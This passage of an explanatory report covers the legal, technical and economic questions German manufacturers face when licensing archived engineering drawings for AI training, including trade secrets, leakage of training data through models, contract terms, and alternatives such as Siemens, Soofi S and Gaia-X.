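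The practical risk is small. Copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death, so if the draughtsman died in 2005, the heirs could object until the end of 2075. But they would first have to learn that a model had been trained on a drawing of a clip, and a single sheet would rarely be worth a lawsuit. The copyright on the nail maker's oldest drawings may already have expired.

A lab could also try to rely on section 44b. It allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for automated analysis, for example to find patterns, unless the rightholder has reserved that use. The lab must delete the copies when it no longer needs them for the analysis. But section 44b is an exception only to copyright, so it doesn't release the firm from a promise to the carmaker.

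### Secrets that the part doesn't reveal

The drawing's technical content may still be a trade secret. According to Mondaq's *Protection without an IP right*, Germany's Trade Secrets Act covers information that has commercial value because people in the trade don't generally know it or can't readily get it. The holder must also have taken secrecy measures appropriate in the circumstances.

The shape of the clip probably fails the first part of this test. According to JD Supra's *New German Act for Trade Secrets Protection Now in Effect*, the law allows anyone to examine, dismantle and measure a product on the market. A competitor could have bought the car in 1975 and measured the clip under a microscope.

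The tool that bent the clip never left the factory, and nobody can tell from a finished clip which tolerance the designer allowed or which earlier version cracked. The founders of General Data consider records of these details the most useful for training. The more an archive contains that a model can't learn from the web, the more likely it is to include trade secrets, so a manufacturer can't expect to keep all its secrets if it sells the valuable part of its archive.

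Which measures are appropriate depends on the firm. The law firm Gowling WLG lists criteria from the official reasons for the law, including the value of the secret, the size of the business, the labelling of documents, and contracts with workers and business partners. A small workshop therefore doesn't need the security of an aircraft maker. The Düsseldorf Court of Appeal, cited in Grünecker's *Trade Secret Protection in Germany*, did not require "optimal protection". A family firm would have a better case with a locked drawing office and confidentiality clauses in its employment contracts than with sixty years of drawings in an open cellar.

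In a dispute, the holder has to prove that its secrecy measures were sufficient. The test dates from 2019, and Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2025* (2025) notes that there is little case law on it so far, so it is hard to predict how a court would treat an archive that its owner guarded carefully in 1974 but had forgotten by 2010.

A firm may license its own secrets because section 3(2) of the Act permits disclosure through a legal transaction such as a contract (WIPO, 2024). But how it does so affects whether the information remains secret. If General Data could pass the tool drawing to three labs that had no duty of confidentiality, the manufacturer would struggle to show that it had taken appropriate care.

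The carmaker's secrets carry more legal risk. A firm that discloses them in breach of contract can be liable, and so can a later recipient who knew, or should have known, that the disclosure was unlawful. A lab therefore has its own reason to ask where each drawing came from. If a dispute arose, General Data, as the intermediary, would probably face legal demands from both the firm and the lab.

### Names and exports

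Engineers' signatures on drawings can be personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers information about identifiable living people. The regulation would apply to an engineer who signed a drawing in 1995 and is now retired, but not to the dead, who account for most of the names on drawings from the 1930s. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) lists the legal basis for training AI on personal data among the main open issues in Germany.

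For most drawings, the firm can easily avoid this problem by blacking out the names before the scans leave the building, since training a model doesn't require them. It should also check the revision table, where engineers often put their initials. The firm should keep the originals in case it needs the names to establish who the author was. Blacking out the names can cause a small problem under section 13 of the Copyright Act, which gives the author of a protected work the right to be named.

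Export law affects fewer drawings but can have more serious consequences. EU Regulation 2021/821 requires a permit to export listed dual-use items (those with both civil and military uses). The list includes technology as well as goods, and technical drawings can count as technology. Emailing a file to San Francisco is an export, and so is letting someone there open it on a German server.

Car door clips and nail machines are almost certainly not on the list. Parts for aircraft engines, some high-precision machine tools, and certain pumps and valves can be on it. MECASYS would have to check especially carefully because of its aerospace and defence work. For many listed items, a general EU permit covers exports to the United States and a few other close partners if the exporter registers and meets the conditions. The permit wouldn't cover a later sale to a lab in China. Military equipment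 has separate national rules, and the German export office, BAFA, can tell a firm which list applies.

### What a model can give away

Even if the firm has every right to license a drawing, a model trained on it may disclose its contents. A model's weights can store enough of a passage for the model to reproduce it. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German music rights society. Simple prompts had produced the lyrics of well-known songs, and the court treated the memorised lyrics as copies inside the model. It also held that section 44b, the text and data mining exception, did not cover them.

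Song lyrics appear on thousands of web pages, which makes them easy to memorise. A clip drawing would appear in only one archive, but a lab may reuse a task many times. In Mechanize's calculation, the model attempts each task 320 times.

Reinforcement learning should leak less of a drawing than training on text does, because the drawing is normally part of the prompt and the algorithm doesn't directly train the model to reproduce it. But this protection is only partial. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero et al., 2025) found that models readily reproduced material from the later phases of their training, including reinforcement learning. And when a lab reuses successful attempts as worked examples, it trains the model to reproduce any dimensions in them.

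The scores also leak information. If two of 64 attempts succeed, the 64 results together carry about 13 bits, enough in principle to pick out one value from about 7,000. That is plenty to reveal a single secret clearance, though a whole drawing contains far more information.

A manufacturer should worry more about a model learning its engineering lessons than about a model copying a sheet, because the lab has paid for the model to learn them. Suppose a nail maker discovered in 1962 that a slightly wider gap stops its cutters from chipping. A model that has learned this from a training task can recommend the wider gap to any competitor who asks about chipped cutters. A filter that blocks copies of training data wouldn't stop this, because the model can give the advice without reproducing any of the drawing. The nail maker loses little if fifty other archives contain the same fix, but if it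 was the only firm that knew, it has lost an advantage and may never find out how.

Ending the licence doesn't undo the training. Training on one drawing changes weights that thousands of other tasks also change, so a lab can't simply remove that drawing's effect. To remove it reliably, the lab would have to go back to a copy of the model from before it used the drawing and repeat all the later training. A lab is unlikely to do this willingly for a set of tasks that cost it $500,000.

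Cheaper methods try to make a finished model forget selected material, with mixed results. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested several that aim to keep the model useful for everything else. On average, the models still retained 21% of what they were supposed to forget. That figure rose to 83% after the researchers compressed the weights to four bits per number, a common way to make models cheaper to run, so the methods had hidden the knowledge more than removed it. If a lab has released the weights for download, or used the model's answers to train a successor, it can't recall those copies.

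### Terms worth asking for

A manufacturer therefore has to secure its protection in the contract before it releases the first scan. General Data's terms are unknown, and there is no public evidence that the company or any of its suppliers has broken a contract or a law.

| Term | What the manufacturer should ask for | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Training tasks only, with no right to make or sell the part | The model learning more than the task was meant to teach |
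| Deletion | Removal of scans, tasks and backups by a fixed date | The model keeping what it has learned |
| No resale | Written consent for each new buyer, who accepts the same duties | The buyer's customers getting the knowledge through the model |
| Audit | Logs of who opened which drawing, and a right to inspect them | Misuse outside the logged system |
| Liability | A fixed penalty for each breach | Disputes over where a leak came from |
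| Exclusivity | A limited period, with the manufacturer's own use reserved | A rival buying similar drawings elsewhere |

MECASYS planned to have an intermediary enforce several of these terms, including the permitted purpose, logging, audit and deletion. Compute-only access would add a technical barrier, since a developer that never receives the files can't resell them, but it wouldn't limit what the model learns. A leading lab would probably refuse to train that way because it would have to put the weights of its best model, its most valuable secret, on somebody else's computers. Small developers with open models have less to lose and are more likely to accept.

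An exclusive licence needs careful wording, because under the Copyright Act an exclusive right shuts out even the author unless the contract reserves the author's own use. A nail maker that signed a broad exclusive licence on similar terms could find that it needed permission to copy its own drawings for spare parts. The Act also lets an author revoke an exclusive right that the holder hasn't used, normally after two years at the earliest. A manufacturer could ask for the same right in its contract, in case General Data licenses the archive but finds no buyer.

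An audit can show who opened a file but not where a model got a particular number. The manufacturer could put a different harmless false detail in each buyer's copy, such as an invented part number. If a model later produced one of those numbers, the manufacturer would know which copy had leaked. A fixed penalty also helps, because the manufacturer wouldn't have to prove how many orders it had lost.

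The manufacturer's biggest risk may be its own liability. Suppose it gets €50,000 for 5,000 drawings and guarantees that it holds the rights to all of them. If 2% belong to customers, it has breached the guarantee on 100 drawings, and a claim from one carmaker could cost it more than the whole fee. Checking every drawing for ten minutes would take about 833 hours, which at €60 an hour would also cost about €50,000.

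The firm can cap its liability at the fee and guarantee only the drawings it has checked. It can avoid most of the checking by starting with drawings of the machines and tools it designed for its own use, which are the least likely to contain a customer's design. For a nail maker, these drawings are also the most instructive and the ones its competitors would most like to see.

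## Germany's other plans for its industrial data

A manufacturer that knows which drawings it may license has alternatives to sending them to an American lab. The German government, the engineering group Siemens and a German research consortium all want to use AI in German industry. Gaia-X, a European association, offers rules for sharing data without giving up control of it. None of them has announced cash payments for old drawings, but some offer other benefits that a manufacturer may value more.

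### The declaration with NVIDIA

On 19 October 2026, at an investment summit in Berlin, Germany's economy and research ministries signed a declaration of intent with NVIDIA, the American company that designs the chips most AI labs train on. The declaration covers physical AI, meaning models for robots, vehicles and, as ntv's *Bund kooperiert mit Nvidia bei Entwicklung von KI-Robotik* (2026) notes, industrial plant. Its aim is to "systematically bring industrial AI into widespread use", according to Telecompaper's *Germany cooperates with Nvidia to advance physical AI*.

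The government wants specialised, open models that draw on German industrial data and engineering expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Germany Seeks to Bring Smaller Firms Into NVIDIA Physical AI Plan* (2026). Two families of NVIDIA models could serve as starting points. Nemotron handles text and images, and Cosmos consists of "world models", which predict how a physical scene will develop. Briski points out in *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (2026) that a company can adapt such open models with its own data and run them on computers it controls. A manufacturer could then use its drawings while keeping them on site. NVIDIA can afford to give models away because they create demand for its chips.

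At the summit, Chancellor Friedrich Merz appealed to the Mittelstand, Germany's small and medium-sized firms, many of them family-owned. "Please open your doors for AI to make use of your data," he said, as quoted in *Germany signs AI partnership with Nvidia at Berlin investment summit* (Stanciuc, 2026). Licensing an archive to General Data would fit a literal reading of that request.

Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO urges German manufacturers to adopt AI* (2026) quotes NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as calling Germany's manufacturing data and expertise "your natural resource, it belongs to the nation". Huang also warned against giving knowledge and value away to other countries, according to Schwarzwälder Bote's *Bundesregierung und Nvidia wollen KI in der Industrie vorantreiben* (2026). General Data's trade seems to be a clear case of this, although NVIDIA also earns money from the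 labs that would buy the tasks. But the nail maker owns its drawings, so it still decides whether to sell them.

Probably little or nothing in the declaration is binding. A declaration of intent normally can't be enforced in court, and the public announcements contain no budget or delivery date. Four days before the signing, the newspaper Handelsblatt reported on a more ambitious proposal, with public investment in the hundreds of millions of euros. The government was expected to pay for computing and training on Deutsche Telekom's cloud. The ministries may still do this, but they haven't publicly committed to it.

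It is also unclear how a small firm would take part. *Federal Government announces AI partnership with Nvidia* (2026), a notice published on the morning of the signing, said about a dozen companies were expected to join, including Siemens, the carmaker Audi and Black Forest Labs, which makes image-generating models. The government wants to reach smaller firms through Plattform Industrie 4.0, a network of policymakers, businesses, researchers and trade groups. The government hasn't explained who would hold a firm's data, who would train the models, or whether firms that contribute would get anything in return.

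NVIDIA also plans to invest in four German start-ups as part of a commitment of nearly $10 billion across Europe. It disclosed no amount for any of them, according to EconoTimes' *German Ministries Sign NVIDIA Declaration to Develop Industrial AI Models* (2026). Avelios Medical makes hospital software, Mirelo generates sound for videos and Reflex Aerospace builds satellites. Only the fourth, Agile Robots, has an obvious use for factory data, and it already trains its models partly on data from its own manufacturing. A robot also learns more from records of movements and forces than from a drawing of the finished part, so these investments are unlikely to create much demand for old archives.

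### Access to Siemens's model

Siemens has a more definite offer. It is developing an Industrial Foundation Model, which it trains on engineering and manufacturing data, and it plans to invest more than €1 billion in industrial AI over three years. Forsdick (2026) reports in *Can Europe's industrial legacy give it an AI advantage?* that companies that contribute data get access to the model, can request new uses for it, and keep ownership of their data, which Siemens uses only for training.

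Peter Koerte, who runs one of Siemens's main divisions, argues that manufacturers trust Siemens because it has worked with them for decades. That trust gives it an advantage over a start-up with three founders. But a promise to use data only for training wouldn't stop a competitor from learning about the nail maker's wider gap through the model. The danger may even be greater than with an AI lab, because Siemens gives contributors access to the model in return for their data, and those contributors are themselves manufacturers.

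The access is worth almost nothing to a firm that no longer designs things. Koerte expects the model to shorten engineering cycles by up to 40%, but that is a forecast for an unfinished product. If a firm employs four design engineers at a cost of €80,000 each and the model saves them 5% of their time, the firm saves €16,000 a year. At that rate, it would take just over three years to match a one-off licence fee of €50,000. If Siemens later sells the same access to firms that contributed nothing, a contributing firm will have gained only the price of a subscription.

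Siemens is also testing AI at its own electronics factory in Erlangen. By the company's own estimate, simulating the production of a new circuit board beforehand could save up to 85% of the engineers' preparation work, and planning with AI could make production up to 20% cheaper. These estimates are for a modern plant. A nail maker with paper drawings would have to digitise them before it could expect similar savings.

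Koerte argues for a specialised model because he thinks words are too imprecise for large language models to work in engineering. This argument looks less convincing now that general models have scored above 0.8 on the newer versions of BenchCAD, the test of models that design with code. A model trained on factory records may still be better at choosing tolerances and planning assembly. But if the labs' general models keep improving this quickly, a firm may contribute its data for access to something it could have bought elsewhere.

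### Soofi S and the firm's own computers

Six research institutes and two start-ups developed Soofi S, a German language model announced in June 2026. They trained it on 27 trillion tokens of text and code, using up to 1,024 graphics processors in a Deutsche Telekom data centre in Munich (Ermisch, *AI made in Germany*, 2026). Soofi S did better than similar models on German-language tasks. Any company can download the weights and run the model on its own hardware, so a manufacturer can use it without trusting anyone else with its records.

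The project's supporters want German firms to have a model that no foreign government can switch off. In mid-June a US authority blocked companies outside the United States from accessing Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model. Jörg Bienert, who co-founded the industry association that coordinates Soofi, described the decision as a wake-up call. But even a German model still needs American technology for its training, because Telekom's industrial cloud, according to NVIDIA, combines Telekom's infrastructure with NVIDIA's platforms.

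Soofi S suits the written part of an archive better than the drawings, because a model trained on text and code can't be expected to read the geometry of a stained drawing from 1950. It could help an employee search German inspection reports, complaint letters and revision notes for the reason behind a change, which would be useful to General Data too.

The archive would add very little to the general training of a model like Soofi S. If 10,000 drawings contained 1,000 tokens of text each, they would total 10 million tokens, or about 0.00004% of the 27 trillion. The drawings could be much more useful as training tasks.

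Contributing drawings to the shared model would also make them public. Soofi's developers want others to be able to check and repeat their work, so, in Bienert's words, "We publish the data that would be needed to recreate the model". This is a serious problem for a firm with trade secrets. Such a firm would do better to download the model and train a private copy itself, keeping both its data and any improvements in-house. Nobody would pay it for this, however, and few nail makers have either suitable computers or someone who knows how to train a model.

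### Gaia-X and data that stays with its owner

Germany and France launched Gaia-X around 2020 to make European companies less dependent on American cloud providers. The association behind the project writes rules for data spaces, which are networks whose members exchange data on agreed terms. Gaia-X does not train models or buy data.

In a typical data space, the manufacturer keeps its files on its own server, or with a provider it has chosen, and publishes only a description, such as "400 drawings of punching tools, 1960–1990". An interested company proves its identity and states what it wants the drawings for. A program called a connector checks whether the request meets the manufacturer's conditions. If it does, the two companies' connectors record an agreement and transfer the files directly. The manufacturer can set a price or refuse to deal with competitors.

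A catalogue of this kind could replace some of General Data's phone calls, which are part of the service it sells. But someone must first scan the sheets, establish which ones the firm may share, and write the descriptions. A family firm is unlikely to spend time and money on this before a buyer has shown interest.

The connector's control also ends once the files arrive. It can block unapproved recipients, but it can't stop an approved one from copying a drawing or training a second model on it, so the manufacturer then depends on its contract, as it would with General Data. To keep technical control, the manufacturer would have to insist on compute-only access, which a leading lab would probably refuse.

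Ciupek (2026) writes in *Souveräner Datenaustausch* that people have declared Gaia-X dead more than once, but that it is attracting attention again as European companies worry about sovereignty. Gaia-X's chief executive, Ulrich Ahle, says new data spaces are emerging mainly in France. A German firm that wants to sell drawings this year may therefore find few buyers, even though the rules are good.

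| Route | Who holds the data | Who trains the model | What the manufacturer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to General Data | The firm keeps the originals and General Data gets copies | An AI lab | Money, on undisclosed terms |
| NVIDIA declaration | Not announced | Not announced | No payment announced |
| Siemens | The firm keeps ownership and Siemens may train on the data | Siemens | Access to the model |
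| Soofi S, private copy | The firm | The consortium, then the firm | A model it can run itself |
| Gaia-X data space | The firm, until it approves a transfer | The approved recipient | Whatever the two sides agree |

A firm can take several of these routes at once unless it grants an exclusive licence. It could run Soofi S on its own computers, share inspection data with Siemens and license a few hundred drawings to General Data. An exclusive licence to General Data could rule out sharing those drawings with Siemens or through a data space, so the higher fee would have to make up for losing both options.

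### Why a car supplier might want the money

Many German manufacturers are short of cash, which model access and better data rules don't provide. AFP's *German auto suppliers branch out as crisis deepens* (2026) attributes the car industry's crisis to fierce competition from China and elsewhere, high American tariffs and weak demand in Europe. Suppliers are looking for business outside the industry. The switch to electric cars makes this more urgent for some of them, such as makers of exhaust pipes or fuel injectors, because electric cars don't need these parts. Once a firm stops making a part, the drawings have little further use in its own factory, so a licence fee for them can look like free money.

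The fee would rarely save a firm. A supplier with 100 employees who cost €60,000 each spends €6 million a year on wages. A fee of €50,000 would cover about three days of wages, and €500,000 would cover a month. The money could pay for a new measuring machine or a few months of work on a product for another industry. There is no public evidence that any struggling German supplier has sold its archive to train AI.

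A firm in trouble is also likely to get worse terms. An owner with a loan payment due on Friday can't spend weeks checking which drawings belong to a carmaker, or wait for a competing offer. If the firm fails, an insolvency administrator has to raise as much money as possible for the creditors, and may consider selling an archive that the owner would never have licensed. The legal limits on customers' drawings would still apply, but the people who knew where those drawings came from might already have left.

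### Leverage or dependence

Anton Leicht and Cristina Caffarra disagree about what Europe should do with its industrial knowledge. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, sees industrial data and skill as leverage with the American labs. Caffarra, a competition economist, thinks working closely with those labs would make Europe even more dependent on them.

*'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (Caffarra, 2026) describes Leicht's essay as proposing a division of labour in which America builds the models and Europe supplies the factories. In Caffarra's paraphrase, the broader case is that Europe can't build its own frontier models and small ones won't be good enough, but American companies want what Europe has because their models would create enormous value in its industry. On this view, Europe can bargain for a share of the profits and for local installations that send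 no data back to California. Caffarra sets out this case to attack it, and its supporters would no doubt put it more favourably.

Caffarra replies that the bargain would not last. To be useful throughout a company, a model would need access to the company's processes, trade secrets, customer contracts, prices and correspondence. The company would then reorganise its work around the model and find it hard to leave. With fewer alternatives, it would have less bargaining power, so its share of the profits would shrink over time. Caffarra doesn't expect contracts to prevent this, because in the long term they are "almost never enforceable". In Caffarra's view, European businesses made the same mistake when they built on American search engines and app stores and trusted the owners to treat them fairly.

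The blocking of Claude Fable 5 in June supports Caffarra's argument, because companies outside the United States lost access at once, whatever they had planned. The comparison with app stores is weaker, since a nail maker can still sell nails without an AI model, while an app developer has few other ways to reach a phone's users. Caffarra also observes that open models, particularly Chinese ones, have come much closer to the best American models. A factory that keeps its data in a form other models can use could switch to an open one, so its dependence will vary with how it sets up the system. Industrial firms rely on long-term contracts all the time. The harder problem is finding out whether the other side has broken one, especially when the evidence is in a model's weights.

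Neither argument applies well to a small firm that licenses disused drawings, because it has almost no leverage. A lab can get drawings from many other manufacturers, or do without them, while the firm's only alternative may be to leave them in the cellar. An archive also loses most of its bargaining value once a lab has trained on it, whereas a working factory produces new data every day and can threaten to stop supplying it. If anyone in this trade gains the kind of leverage Leicht has in mind, it is more likely to be an intermediary with fifty archives than any one of the families that supplied them.

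Caffarra's main worry, that a company will be unable to leave, doesn't apply either. The firm can license scans without installing any American software, showing anyone its current prices or changing how it works. Once paid, it never has to deal with the lab again. The doubt about whether the firm could enforce its contract still applies.

The sale can still harm other German firms. Suppose ten nail makers all know a way to stop cutters from chipping, and each would lose €20,000 in profit if foreign competitors learned it from an AI model. If one of them licenses its drawings for €50,000, it makes a net gain of €30,000, but the ten firms together lose €200,000 and gain only €50,000. Each firm has the same incentive to sell, and a stronger one if it expects another to sell first, because it would then lose the €20,000 anyway and might miss the fee. Caffarra's concern about Europe as a whole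 can therefore be justified even when every individual sale makes sense for the seller.

The ten firms could avoid this by negotiating together, perhaps through their trade association, and refusing any offer below €200,000. They would then have some of the leverage Leicht describes. But because they are rivals, they would need advice on competition law first. The plan would also fail if even one of them signed alone.
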